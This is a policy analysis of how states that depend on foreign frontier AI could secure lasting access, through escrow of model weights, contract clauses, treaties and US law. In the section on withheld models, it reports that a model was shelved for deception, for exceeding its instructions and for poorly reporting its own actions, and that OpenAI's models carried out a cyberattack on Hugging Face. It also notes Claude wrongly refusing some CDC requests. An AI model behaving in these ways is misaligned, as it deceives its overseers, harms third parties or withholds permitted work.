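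Keeping an insolvent AI company's service running might be easier to fund than the companies' losses suggest. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. An administrator could stop the research, reject the surplus computing contracts and probably pay for the service from its income. That would suit a hospital that needed its software to keep working, but it would not fulfil a promise of lasting access to the best models, since the company would have stopped making them.

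A supplier can also prepare for its own failure. Large American banks must give regulators "living wills", which are plans for closing in an orderly way. An AI supplier's plan could name a company to take over its customers, offer bonuses to the engineers it needed most, and set aside a reserve to run the service in the meantime. At the rate of early 2026, serving all of Anthropic's customers for a year would cost about $4.8 billion, or 3 percent of the money the company had available in September. Growing demand has since raised that figure, and staff would cost extra. The reserve would have to sit in a trust beyond creditors' reach, because a living will doesn't bind a bankruptcy court. Even with those costs, the precaution is cheap, and a beneficiary state could reasonably insist on it.

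### A copy of the model in escrow

Escrow means depositing an asset with a third party, who releases it on agreed conditions. Software customers have long used it to get a program's source code if the developer fails. For a frontier model it could work like this:

1. The supplier deposits the weights of each new model, in encrypted form, along with the software that runs it.
2. The escrow agent loads the deposit on a test system and checks that its answers match those of the live service.
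3. The supplier stops providing the service, and the agent confirms that the conditions for release are met.
4. The agent gives the decryption keys to an operator chosen in advance, who starts the model on computing power that the parties have already paid for.

A clause that releases the weights merely because the supplier has filed for bankruptcy could fail for the same reason as OpenAI's termination clause. A clause that releases them when the supplier stops performing, for example after ten days without service, is safer. The beneficiary state should also receive a licence to the weights when it signs, even if it can use the licence only after release. Section 365(n) protects agreements that supplement a licence, which can include an escrow agreement. Creditors would probably still object, since every additional copy makes the weights less valuable to a buyer.

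The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Running the model for a whole country takes much more hardware. Suppose five million people each use 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That comes to 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.2 million a second. If a server with eight chips produces 10,000 tokens a second, and the busiest hour needs three times the average, the country needs about 2,800 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, they cost $74 million a year. If each person instead had AI agents that used a million tokens a day, the bill would be $3.7 billion a year.

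These inputs are invented, but they show why escrow without prepaid computing power would leave a state with a file it couldn't use. A state that prepaid a cloud company would be an unsecured creditor again if that company failed. It could avoid this risk by owning the chips or by keeping the money in a trust that paid the cloud company monthly.

An operator would need more than weights and chips. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and software written for one kind has to be adapted to run on another. A commercial service may also combine several models. Fable 5, for example, passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a deposit of Fable 5's weights alone would have left out part of the product and its safeguards. The operator would also need engineers who knew the system, and the supplier's best engineers would probably have new jobs by then. Mondaq's *What if your software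 provider goes bankrupt* warns that even with ordinary software, access does little good without the means to maintain or update it.

Escrow also creates a security problem. A second copy of a model that can find and exploit software flaws would be a target for thieves, so a supplier might refuse to deposit its most capable models. If the agent kept the copy in the United States, the American government could order it not to release the weights abroad. The government could also object in advance to a deposit held elsewhere.

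If everything worked, the state would have the company's last finished model and, by Finke's estimate, about seven months to find a new supplier before the best Chinese models caught up with that model.

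## What happens when a company's leaders, owners or policies change?

Even a solvent company can stop serving a country. Its leaders or owners may change, or it may change which customers it serves, withhold or retire a model, or get into a dispute with a customer or its own government. All of these have happened at leading AI companies since 2023, but only some interrupted anyone's access.

### New leaders and new owners

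On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and its directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days the company had appointed two interim chief executives and then reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

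ChatGPT kept running all week, but if the staff had quit as they had threatened, OpenAI would have had models and customers but hardly any engineers. Microsoft was much better protected than other customers because it had a licence to OpenAI's models and ran them in its own data centres. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that Microsoft's customers needn't worry even if OpenAI disappeared.

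In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October its business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent and extended its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032.

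When Estonia made its schools agreement with OpenAI in February 2025, it couldn't have known who would control the company by the end of the year. OpenAI's restructuring doesn't seem to have affected Estonian pupils. But Microsoft used the restructuring negotiations to secure about seven years of access, and no published agreement with a government lasts nearly that long.

### A change in whom the company serves

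In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in countries it did not officially support, including China, about two weeks' notice that it would block them from 9 July. Many had been getting around the existing restrictions. Some Chinese businesses could still reach the models through Microsoft's cloud, and Chinese AI companies quickly offered to move developers to their own models. Developers in a state that had given up frontier development would have no such domestic companies to turn to.

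In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it did not support, such as China. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore therefore lost access even though Anthropic served Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

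Under a rule like this, a national telephone company could lose its AI supplier if a Chinese investor raised its stake from 49 to 51 percent. A treaty that promised access to "the country" would have to specify whether that included companies with foreign owners.

### A model withheld or retired

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety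 Concerns*).

The predecessor was also late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was delayed by some weeks, partly because OpenAI had paused new training for two weeks. The pause followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's own models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

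No customer had a contractual right to GPT-6.1, so nobody lost a service they already used. They kept the older model and waited.

Retiring a model is more disruptive because people already rely on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after they complained. Developers kept access to GPT-4o throughout, so British officials could still run their Consult tool, which used it. When a supplier does retire a model, a ministry whose tool depends on it usually has to repeat its testing. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but did not promise to keep running them for customers.

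### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February 2026. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help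 the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company.

Hegseth had used two different laws, and two courts have reached opposite results:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.
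- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

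The courts also disagreed about the risk that a supplier will change or restrict a model its customers depend on. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent some uses, or that an overly restricted model would shut down during an operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system and could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. A foreign ministry with ordinary hosted access lacks this protection, because its supplier can change the model overnight.

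A supplier can cause such problems unintentionally. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic corrected the problem. A foreign health ministry could face the same refusals and might have to wait longer for a correction.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) sides with the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system. A beneficiary state could fairly make the same argument about AI systems its hospitals rely on. The Pentagon, however, could tell Anthropic that many other vendors were available.

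Hegseth's other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, should worry foreign customers more. The act lets the US government require companies to fill its defence orders before others. If computing power ran short, the government might use the act to put American agencies ahead of a beneficiary state. Anthropic could then be unable to deliver the promised capacity, even if it were willing to serve that state and free to export to it.

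### Starlink in Ukraine and Microsoft in India

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, after Russia invaded in February 2022. People still dispute how SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, used that dependence. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first said that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had not been active, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account.

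A Reuters investigation in July 2025 reported a different incident, in which Musk ordered a cut in coverage in late September 2022, including in the Kherson region, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake territory. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify the errors. Even if only Musk's own account of Crimea is true, one executive made a decision about a foreign army's communications that its government could not overrule.

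Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy after the European Union put the company under sanctions on 18 July 2025. Nayara is partly owned by Russia's Rosneft and operates India's second-largest single-site oil refinery. It sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July and said it had lost access to its own data despite "fully paid-up licences", according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Outlook Business reports that Nayara switched to Rediff, an Indian email provider, but could not recover old messages and files stored with Microsoft. Microsoft restored service on 30 July, so the interruption lasted at most 12 days.

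Two points remain contested:

- **Whether the sanctions required the suspension.** Nayara said that Microsoft had acted solely on its own "unilateral interpretation" of them, as WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU, according to IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).
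- **Why service came back.** Nayara said the court had disposed of the case in its favour, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). But Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that Nayara withdrew the petition after Microsoft had reconnected it.

The lawsuit probably helped, since Microsoft restored service two days after Nayara filed it. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the refinery's production cut that month to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so the loss of email was not the main cause.

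No American export order or Indian law had barred Microsoft from serving Nayara. A company that operates worldwide may follow the strictest rule that could apply to any part of its business, so a beneficiary state could lose access because of a government that has no role in its treaty.

### Microsoft's promise to go to court

Three months before the Nayara dispute, Microsoft announced five "digital commitments" to Europe. It said it would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend cloud operations there, including in court. RTTNews reports that Microsoft promised to make this a legally binding clause in its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, considered such an order "exceedingly unlikely" but said that customers wanted "more than words".

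The clause gives governments more than the British memoranda do, because a European ministry could claim a breach of contract if Microsoft complied with a shutdown demand without contesting it. Microsoft has also sued earlier American administrations. ITPro's *Microsoft says it’ll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands* reports that a board of European nationals would oversee the company's European data centres.

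A duty to contest an order differs from a duty to keep the service running. RTTNews describes Microsoft as promising to fight "before complying", but the pledge as Smith worded it does not cover what happens to customers in the meantime. Anthropic fought the Pentagon vigorously and still needed more than five months to win in San Francisco. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage military procurement during an armed conflict. Those judges might not give much more weight to a foreign customer's loss of service.

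According to Fortune, Microsoft would give European partners access to code stored in Switzerland if it lost in court. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be weights held in escrow, with chips and engineers ready to run them. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, adds that litigation protects customers only if the American government obeys its courts.

Microsoft's pledge covers orders to suspend operations in Europe. It does not restrict the company's own decisions about whom to serve, and it would not have helped Nayara, an Indian customer that lost its service after European sanctions.

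### What could bind the next management?

A contract normally survives a change of chief executive, because the company is the party to it. A buyer that acquires the whole company usually takes over its contracts as well. The main weakness is the termination clauses already in those contracts. If Anthropic can end a standard agreement on 30 days' notice, so can whoever buys Anthropic. A memorandum of understanding is usually not legally binding, so new managers can abandon it without breaching a contract.

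A change-of-control clause usually lets the customer leave if its supplier gets a new owner, which doesn't help a state that has no other supplier. A beneficiary state would need a clause that requires the supplier to get the buyer's written commitment to continue the service before the sale closes, and that releases the model's weights from escrow if the buyer later stops it. The clause could also fix a payment in advance. The ministry that would have to spend $60 million on moving to another model should ask for at least that amount, with no cap based on its annual fees.

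A company's charter can bind its directors, but outsiders can seldom enforce it. OpenAI's directors, like Anthropic's, must now balance profit against the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law those people cannot sue over that balance, but stockholders can if they own 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. A beneficiary state could therefore buy the right to sue Anthropic quite cheaply, now that its shares are publicly traded. The state would probably lose, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

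Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 so that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board. The company said at the time that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The trust benefits the public by making new owners less likely to put profit above everything else. Its value to a beneficiary state is less certain, because the trustees are supposed to consider humanity's long-term interest and could sincerely conclude that fewer countries should have a dangerous model. OpenAI's experience in 2023 also suggests that formal control of a board may give little actual power if the employees and the main investor are ready to leave.

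Governments can also hold a golden share, which gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. Its veto covers decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration used it that September to stop U.S. Steel from ending production at a plant in Illinois.

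A golden share could therefore stop owners from closing an operation. But if the American government held one in an AI company, it would gain more power over the company, and it can already cut off foreign users. The United States would be very unlikely to let a foreign state hold such a veto over a leading AI developer. A beneficiary state might get one over a local subsidiary that owned the data centre and held the current weights. It could then block the subsidiary's shutdown or sale, but could not make the parent company send the next model.

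### Do reputation and revenue restrain companies?

These devices may matter less than a company's interest in keeping customers. A supplier that abandons one government gives every other government a reason to look elsewhere. It also loses the fees. Microsoft made its European pledge because customers were worried, without any law requiring it. The cases give this argument some support:

| Case | What the company risked | What it did |
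| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's board crisis, 2023 | Most of its staff and its main investor's support | Kept serving customers and reinstated Altman |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Its standing with Ukraine and its allies | Refused to extend coverage, by Musk's account |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | Low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue | Excluded the customers |
| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | Its reputation in a large market, and a lawsuit | Suspended service, then restored it within days |
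| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million and, by its account, billions in other business | Kept its two restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A planned launch while OpenAI prepared to sell shares | Did not release the model |

Commercial pressure worked fastest where a company had cut off paying customers and could easily reverse its decision, as with Nayara and GPT-4o, but it prevented neither interruption. Where leaders had a strong reason to resist this pressure, they accepted the commercial loss. Their willingness to do so could reassure a beneficiary state if their principles included keeping promises abroad, but that reassurance would depend on who was in charge.

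A company also has a reputation with its own government. Excluding Chinese-owned firms probably helped Anthropic in Washington, even if it hurt the company in Asia. Bove pointed out in July that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed Anthropic's share sale, which gave the company a reason to cooperate after the June order. A small state paying $100 million a year would provide only about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

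Reputation therefore protects a large and visible group of customers reasonably well against a sudden, unexplained cut-off, but it does little to protect one small country that the supplier's home government dislikes.

### Would a guarantee of the newest model make a company release it too early?

A change in a company's plans could be expensive, depending on what the guarantee promises. Suppose a treaty had required OpenAI to give a beneficiary state its next model by 31 October 2026, with a penalty of $1 million for each day of delay. If OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 and delivered another model on 30 November, it would have owed $30 million, a small sum for a company of its size. With 20 such states, it would have owed $600 million at a time when it was struggling to raise money.

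Political pressure might be stronger than the penalty. If the American government had promised the model by treaty, OpenAI would have put the government in breach by shelving it, and officials would have had a reason to pressure OpenAI's safety staff.

A safer guarantee would promise equal treatment. The beneficiary state would receive the best model that the supplier sells to domestic customers, on the same day and with the same safeguards. Under such a guarantee, OpenAI would not have owed any state GPT-6.1, because it did not release the model to anyone. The supplier would have no deadline to meet, but the state would have a claim if it were the only one left out.

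Equal treatment is harder to define when a company releases a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The treaty would have to specify how many outside users count as a release and whether the state's own agencies qualify as partners. Models that a company uses only internally are harder still, because if its researchers worked with a much stronger model for a year before customers got it, the beneficiary state would fall far behind without any breach of the treaty. But requiring the company to hand over such a model would again pressure it to release something it considers unsafe.

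Companies also judge risks differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on models while Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. A beneficiary state can't easily tell from outside whether a delay is prudent, excessive or an excuse. Equal treatment helps here, since a supplier that withholds a model from everyone loses sales. A supplier that withholds a model only from certain countries should have to show an outside examiner the evidence and get the examiner's agreement. During a genuine safety delay, the supplier could keep the previous model running at the full promised capacity and pay no daily fine.

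## Can a state make a more reliable promise than a company?

Only a government can promise not to order a company to cut off access, though the company can promise to contest such an order. After June 2026, when the United States cut off access even for its G7 allies, a beneficiary state would want this promise from the supplier's home state, in a form that outlasts the officials who made it. The beneficiary would also need to know who would run the model if the company refused.

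### What a treaty adds

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the main rules on making and ending treaties between states. A second Vienna convention, of 1986, extends the rules to international organisations, but neither convention covers companies.

After Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. Britain argued that the company's 1933 agreement with Iran was also a treaty between the two governments, because the League of Nations had helped to bring it about. In 1952 the judges held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, and that they had no jurisdiction. The court would very probably reach the same conclusions about OpenAI's agreement with Estonia.

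A treaty binds the state itself, so the obligation continues under a new president. A state also cannot normally use its own law to excuse a breach. If the United States promised by treaty to supply frontier models and Congress later banned their export, the United States would still be obliged under international law to supply them.

A treaty can also restrain a government's licensing power. The 2007 Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty between the United States and Britain lets approved British companies and public bodies receive many American military goods without individual export licences. The Senate did not approve it until 2010, and it came into force only in 2012. The treaty also let the United States exclude sensitive technologies, and exporters made little use of the arrangement. An AI treaty with similar exclusions could leave out the models the beneficiary state wanted.

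### What it takes to bind the United States

American officials could record a promise of access in four main forms:

| Form | Who must approve it | Binding in international law? | Effect in American courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Yes | Equal to a federal statute if "self-executing"; otherwise it needs legislation |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses of Congress | Yes | Whatever the approving statute provides |
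| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | Uncertain, and it normally cannot override a statute |
| Memorandum of understanding | The officials who sign it | Usually not | None |

The Congressional Research Service (2015), which advises Congress, explains that many treaties and executive agreements are not self-executing, so American courts can't enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Suppose a ratified treaty promised a country access to American models, and the Commerce Department then sent the supplier a letter forbidding it. A lawsuit against the letter would have to succeed at each of these steps:

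1. The promise is legally binding.
2. The treaty is self-executing, or Congress has passed a law to implement it.
3. Congress has not passed a conflicting law since.
4. The treaty or the law gives the person suing a right that a court can enforce.

A state can make an international commitment that its own courts will not enforce. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had not told José Medellín and 50 other Mexicans facing execution that they could contact their consulate, and required American courts to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international obligation to obey the judgment, but held by six votes to three that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction was binding law in Texas, because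 Congress had never made it so. Texas executed Medellín that August, although the ICJ had ordered a stay.

If the United States promised only that it "undertakes to" provide access, the promise might fail in the same way. The beneficiary state should therefore ask Congress to pass a specific rule, such as one exempting a named country's ministries from export licensing for any model on general sale to Americans. The rule should also let those ministries sue, because the export control statute of 2018 exempts most licensing decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review.

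Congress can override an earlier treaty in domestic law, according to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law. Doing so would put the United States in breach of the treaty, so judges try to read the new statute as compatible with it. But if Congress clearly states that it intends to override the treaty, judges have to follow the statute.

Approval by two-thirds of the Senate may still be worth seeking. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), Julian Nyarko found that American agreements made as treaties outlasted those made as executive agreements. Part of the difference may come from selection, since a president is more likely to send a promise to the Senate when he or she expects it to have broad, lasting support. Even so, a beneficiary state could learn something from the vote, because a guarantee that only 55 senators would support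 today probably won't survive several changes of government.

### The ways out

Most treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. American presidents have generally withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. In 1979 senators sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case. Congress can make withdrawal harder, as it did in 2023 by barring any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

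A long notice period would help a beneficiary state more than it would help the parties to an ordinary treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 after the required six months' notice. Six months is too short to build an AI programme. A clause that keeps obligations in force after withdrawal would be better. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Investors could still bring claims against Italy after it left in 2016.

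Security exceptions allow a government to stop meeting its obligations under a treaty without leaving it. Trade agreements often permit any action a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself when such a clause applies. In 2022 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rejected that argument in a dispute over American steel and aluminium tariffs. The US government kept the tariffs and appealed to a WTO body that could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges.

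The order of June 2026 was a security measure, so an access treaty with a security exception might not have prevented it. A treaty without one would be unrealistic, because no government would agree to keep exporting a model that its officials thought could disable power grids. A workable clause could allow a 30-day suspension, require the government to show its evidence to an agreed expert panel, and restore access unless the panel confirmed the danger. It could also require the same restrictions for domestic users, which would discourage governments from using security as a pretext.

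A government might argue instead that circumstances had changed. The Vienna Convention allows this only if the change was unforeseen, the old circumstances were an essential basis for the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary used this argument to justify ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, citing the end of communism, the project's falling economic value and new environmental knowledge. The ICJ rejected it in 1997. A home state would have similar difficulty claiming that models had become unexpectedly powerful, since the parties to an access treaty would expect them to improve. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

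### How the US–UK deal stopped

The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, signed on 18 September 2025, shows that cooperation between governments can stop without either of them breaking the agreement. The deal is a memorandum that commits neither side to spending money. Under the White House text, it becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal.

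That December, the United States suspended the technology deal to get concessions on food safety rules and industrial goods, according to Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks first, as Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* reports. TechInformed connects this demand with the condition in the memorandum. The trade condition let Washington stop much sooner than ending the deal by written notice, which either government could also do but which takes 180 days by default.

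Britain had no legal claim under the deal. Its technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it a "political and policy-level understanding" in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

The deal has since partly resumed. The two governments reopened its civil nuclear part in January 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026), which summarises a letter of 8 May from the trade minister, Chris Bryant. Bryant wrote that the deal as a whole was still paused and that its ministerial working group would meet only when cooperation resumed in full. In September the two defence ministries announced a separate partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). On 27 October, Kirkwood (2026) still called the revival partial in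 *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, with disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules unresolved.

The tax is a 2 percent charge on large technology companies' revenue from British users. In March a senior British official, Kate Joseph, said that neither it nor online safety had been a major feature of the trade talks (Business and Trade Committee, 2026, *Oral evidence*). The committee also heard that the tax should raise about £1 billion in 2026–27. By August the British government was signalling that it might reconsider the tax, after President Trump threatened tariffs of 100 percent (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). A country that had given up developing frontier AI would find it even harder to refuse such a request.

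The deal never promised Britain a model, so its suspension is weak evidence of how the United States would treat a binding guarantee of access. It does show how readily a government will use cooperation on technology as leverage in an unrelated dispute. An access treaty should at least not be conditional on progress in other areas. The beneficiary state would then have a legal claim if the United States suspended access over food standards, though the United States could still threaten tariffs.

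### How often do states leave treaties?

States seldom withdraw from multilateral agreements or international organisations. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. That is roughly one withdrawal for every three or four agreements, many of which had dozens of parties. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas's *Hello, Goodbye* (2019) found about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when a leading state had already left.

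These averages probably overstate how reliable an access treaty would be. They include postal, fisheries and customs agreements that are easy to keep, and they count only formal exits. The US–UK deal would not have counted as an exit even if it had been a treaty, because the United States suspended its part without leaving. The United States also has a worse than average record on politically contested agreements. It joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

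In the earlier example, a state that had come to depend on foreign AI needed a 57 percent chance that the promise would last. If it needs access for 20 years and the chance of collapse is the same each year, that chance must be below about 2.8 percent a year. At 1 percent a year, the promise has an 82 percent chance of lasting 20 years, and at 5 percent, a 36 percent chance. A guarantee from a government that usually keeps its word may therefore still be too weak to justify so large a sacrifice.

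### Who would run the model?

A home state that keeps its export policy open only removes an obstacle to foreign access. The United States does not own Claude or GPT, and a president has no general power to make their developers serve foreigners. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority to do so.

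Congress has given presidents some authority through the Defense Production Act of 1950, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Priority orders under the act must promote national defence, which the act defines to include "military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation". Such orders might therefore cover an allied army's use of Claude, or perhaps a power grid's, but schools and tax offices would be much harder to include.

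A company may also reject an order for a service that it does not supply. It could try this argument if the government demanded a version of a model without its usual restrictions, or a private copy of the weights for a country that previously had only hosted access. A court might disagree, but the country would have to wait for the ruling. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

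The Pentagon has arrangements with several allied governments, including Australia, Britain and India, under which each side helps the other get priority deliveries from defence companies. These arrangements show that the United States will sometimes move a foreign customer up the queue. But they aren't legally binding, and Washington would decide each request for computing power when its own agencies might want the same capacity.

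Procurement is a gentler way to obtain supply. The US government could require AI companies to serve treaty partners as a condition of its contracts with them. How well this works depends on how much a company needs the government's business. Anthropic was willing to risk its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most a little over 1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The government could also buy capacity itself and pass it on. It does this with weapons through its Foreign Military Sales programme, buying from American manufacturers and reselling to other governments. The foreign buyer has a contract with the United States. But under American law, these contracts must let the United States cancel or suspend them in "unusual and compelling circumstances" if the national interest requires it.

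Even a direct contract with the American government can leave a paying customer without the product. Pakistan paid about $658 million towards 28 F-16 fighter jets that the United States then withheld. A 1985 law made military aid and sales conditional on the president certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon, and President George H. W. Bush did not certify this in 1990. Eight years later, the United States agreed to settle what it still owed by paying about $325 million and supplying goods worth $140 million, including wheat.

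Buying AI capacity for decades would also raise a budget problem. The Antideficiency Act normally bars officials from committing money before Congress has provided it. A president could promise to pay for a country's access until 2045, but later Congresses would have to vote for the money.

Congress could remove some of these limits by requiring frontier developers by law to serve treaty partners at a reasonable price, much as electricity companies have to serve everyone in their area, but no law could make an insolvent company train its next model. A government with more direct control over its companies, such as China's, could more easily order them either to provide access or to cut it off.

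### Promising a result or promising to try

A company's home state is not automatically responsible when the company cuts off a foreign country. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials and of companies that exercise governmental powers, and for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls. Anthropic's decision to leave an unprofitable market would therefore not be attributed to its home state, but a cut-off ordered by that state's officials would be, even if a company engineer turned off the service.

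Informal requests are harder to classify. If the White House asks a company to withhold a model and the company agrees, the beneficiary state would have to prove that the request was an instruction. The company may have been willing anyway, and the request may have been made only by telephone. A treaty could count any cut-off that follows a government request as the government's own act.

The state may also promise more than international law would otherwise require of it. The wording of the promise then determines which failures it has to answer for. Leaving aside any security exception, three possible promises would work like this:

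| Why access stops | "We will not block it" | "We will use our best efforts to maintain it" | "We will ensure it" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The home state bans the export | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| The supplier becomes insolvent | No breach | Breach only if the government did too little | Breach |
| The supplier drops the country | No breach | Breach only if the government did too little | Breach |
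| The supplier withholds an unsafe model from everyone | No breach | Probably no breach | Breach, unless the treaty excuses it |

Even a state's promise to "ensure" something may not guarantee the result. In 2011 an international tribunal advised on mining in the deep seabed, where a state must sponsor each private company and "ensure" that it follows the rules. The judges decided that the state had to do its utmost, for example by passing and enforcing suitable laws, but did not have to guarantee the company's compliance. To guarantee access to AI, a treaty would have to say directly that if the supplier stops for any reason, the home state will provide an equivalent service within a fixed number of days or pay a fixed sum.

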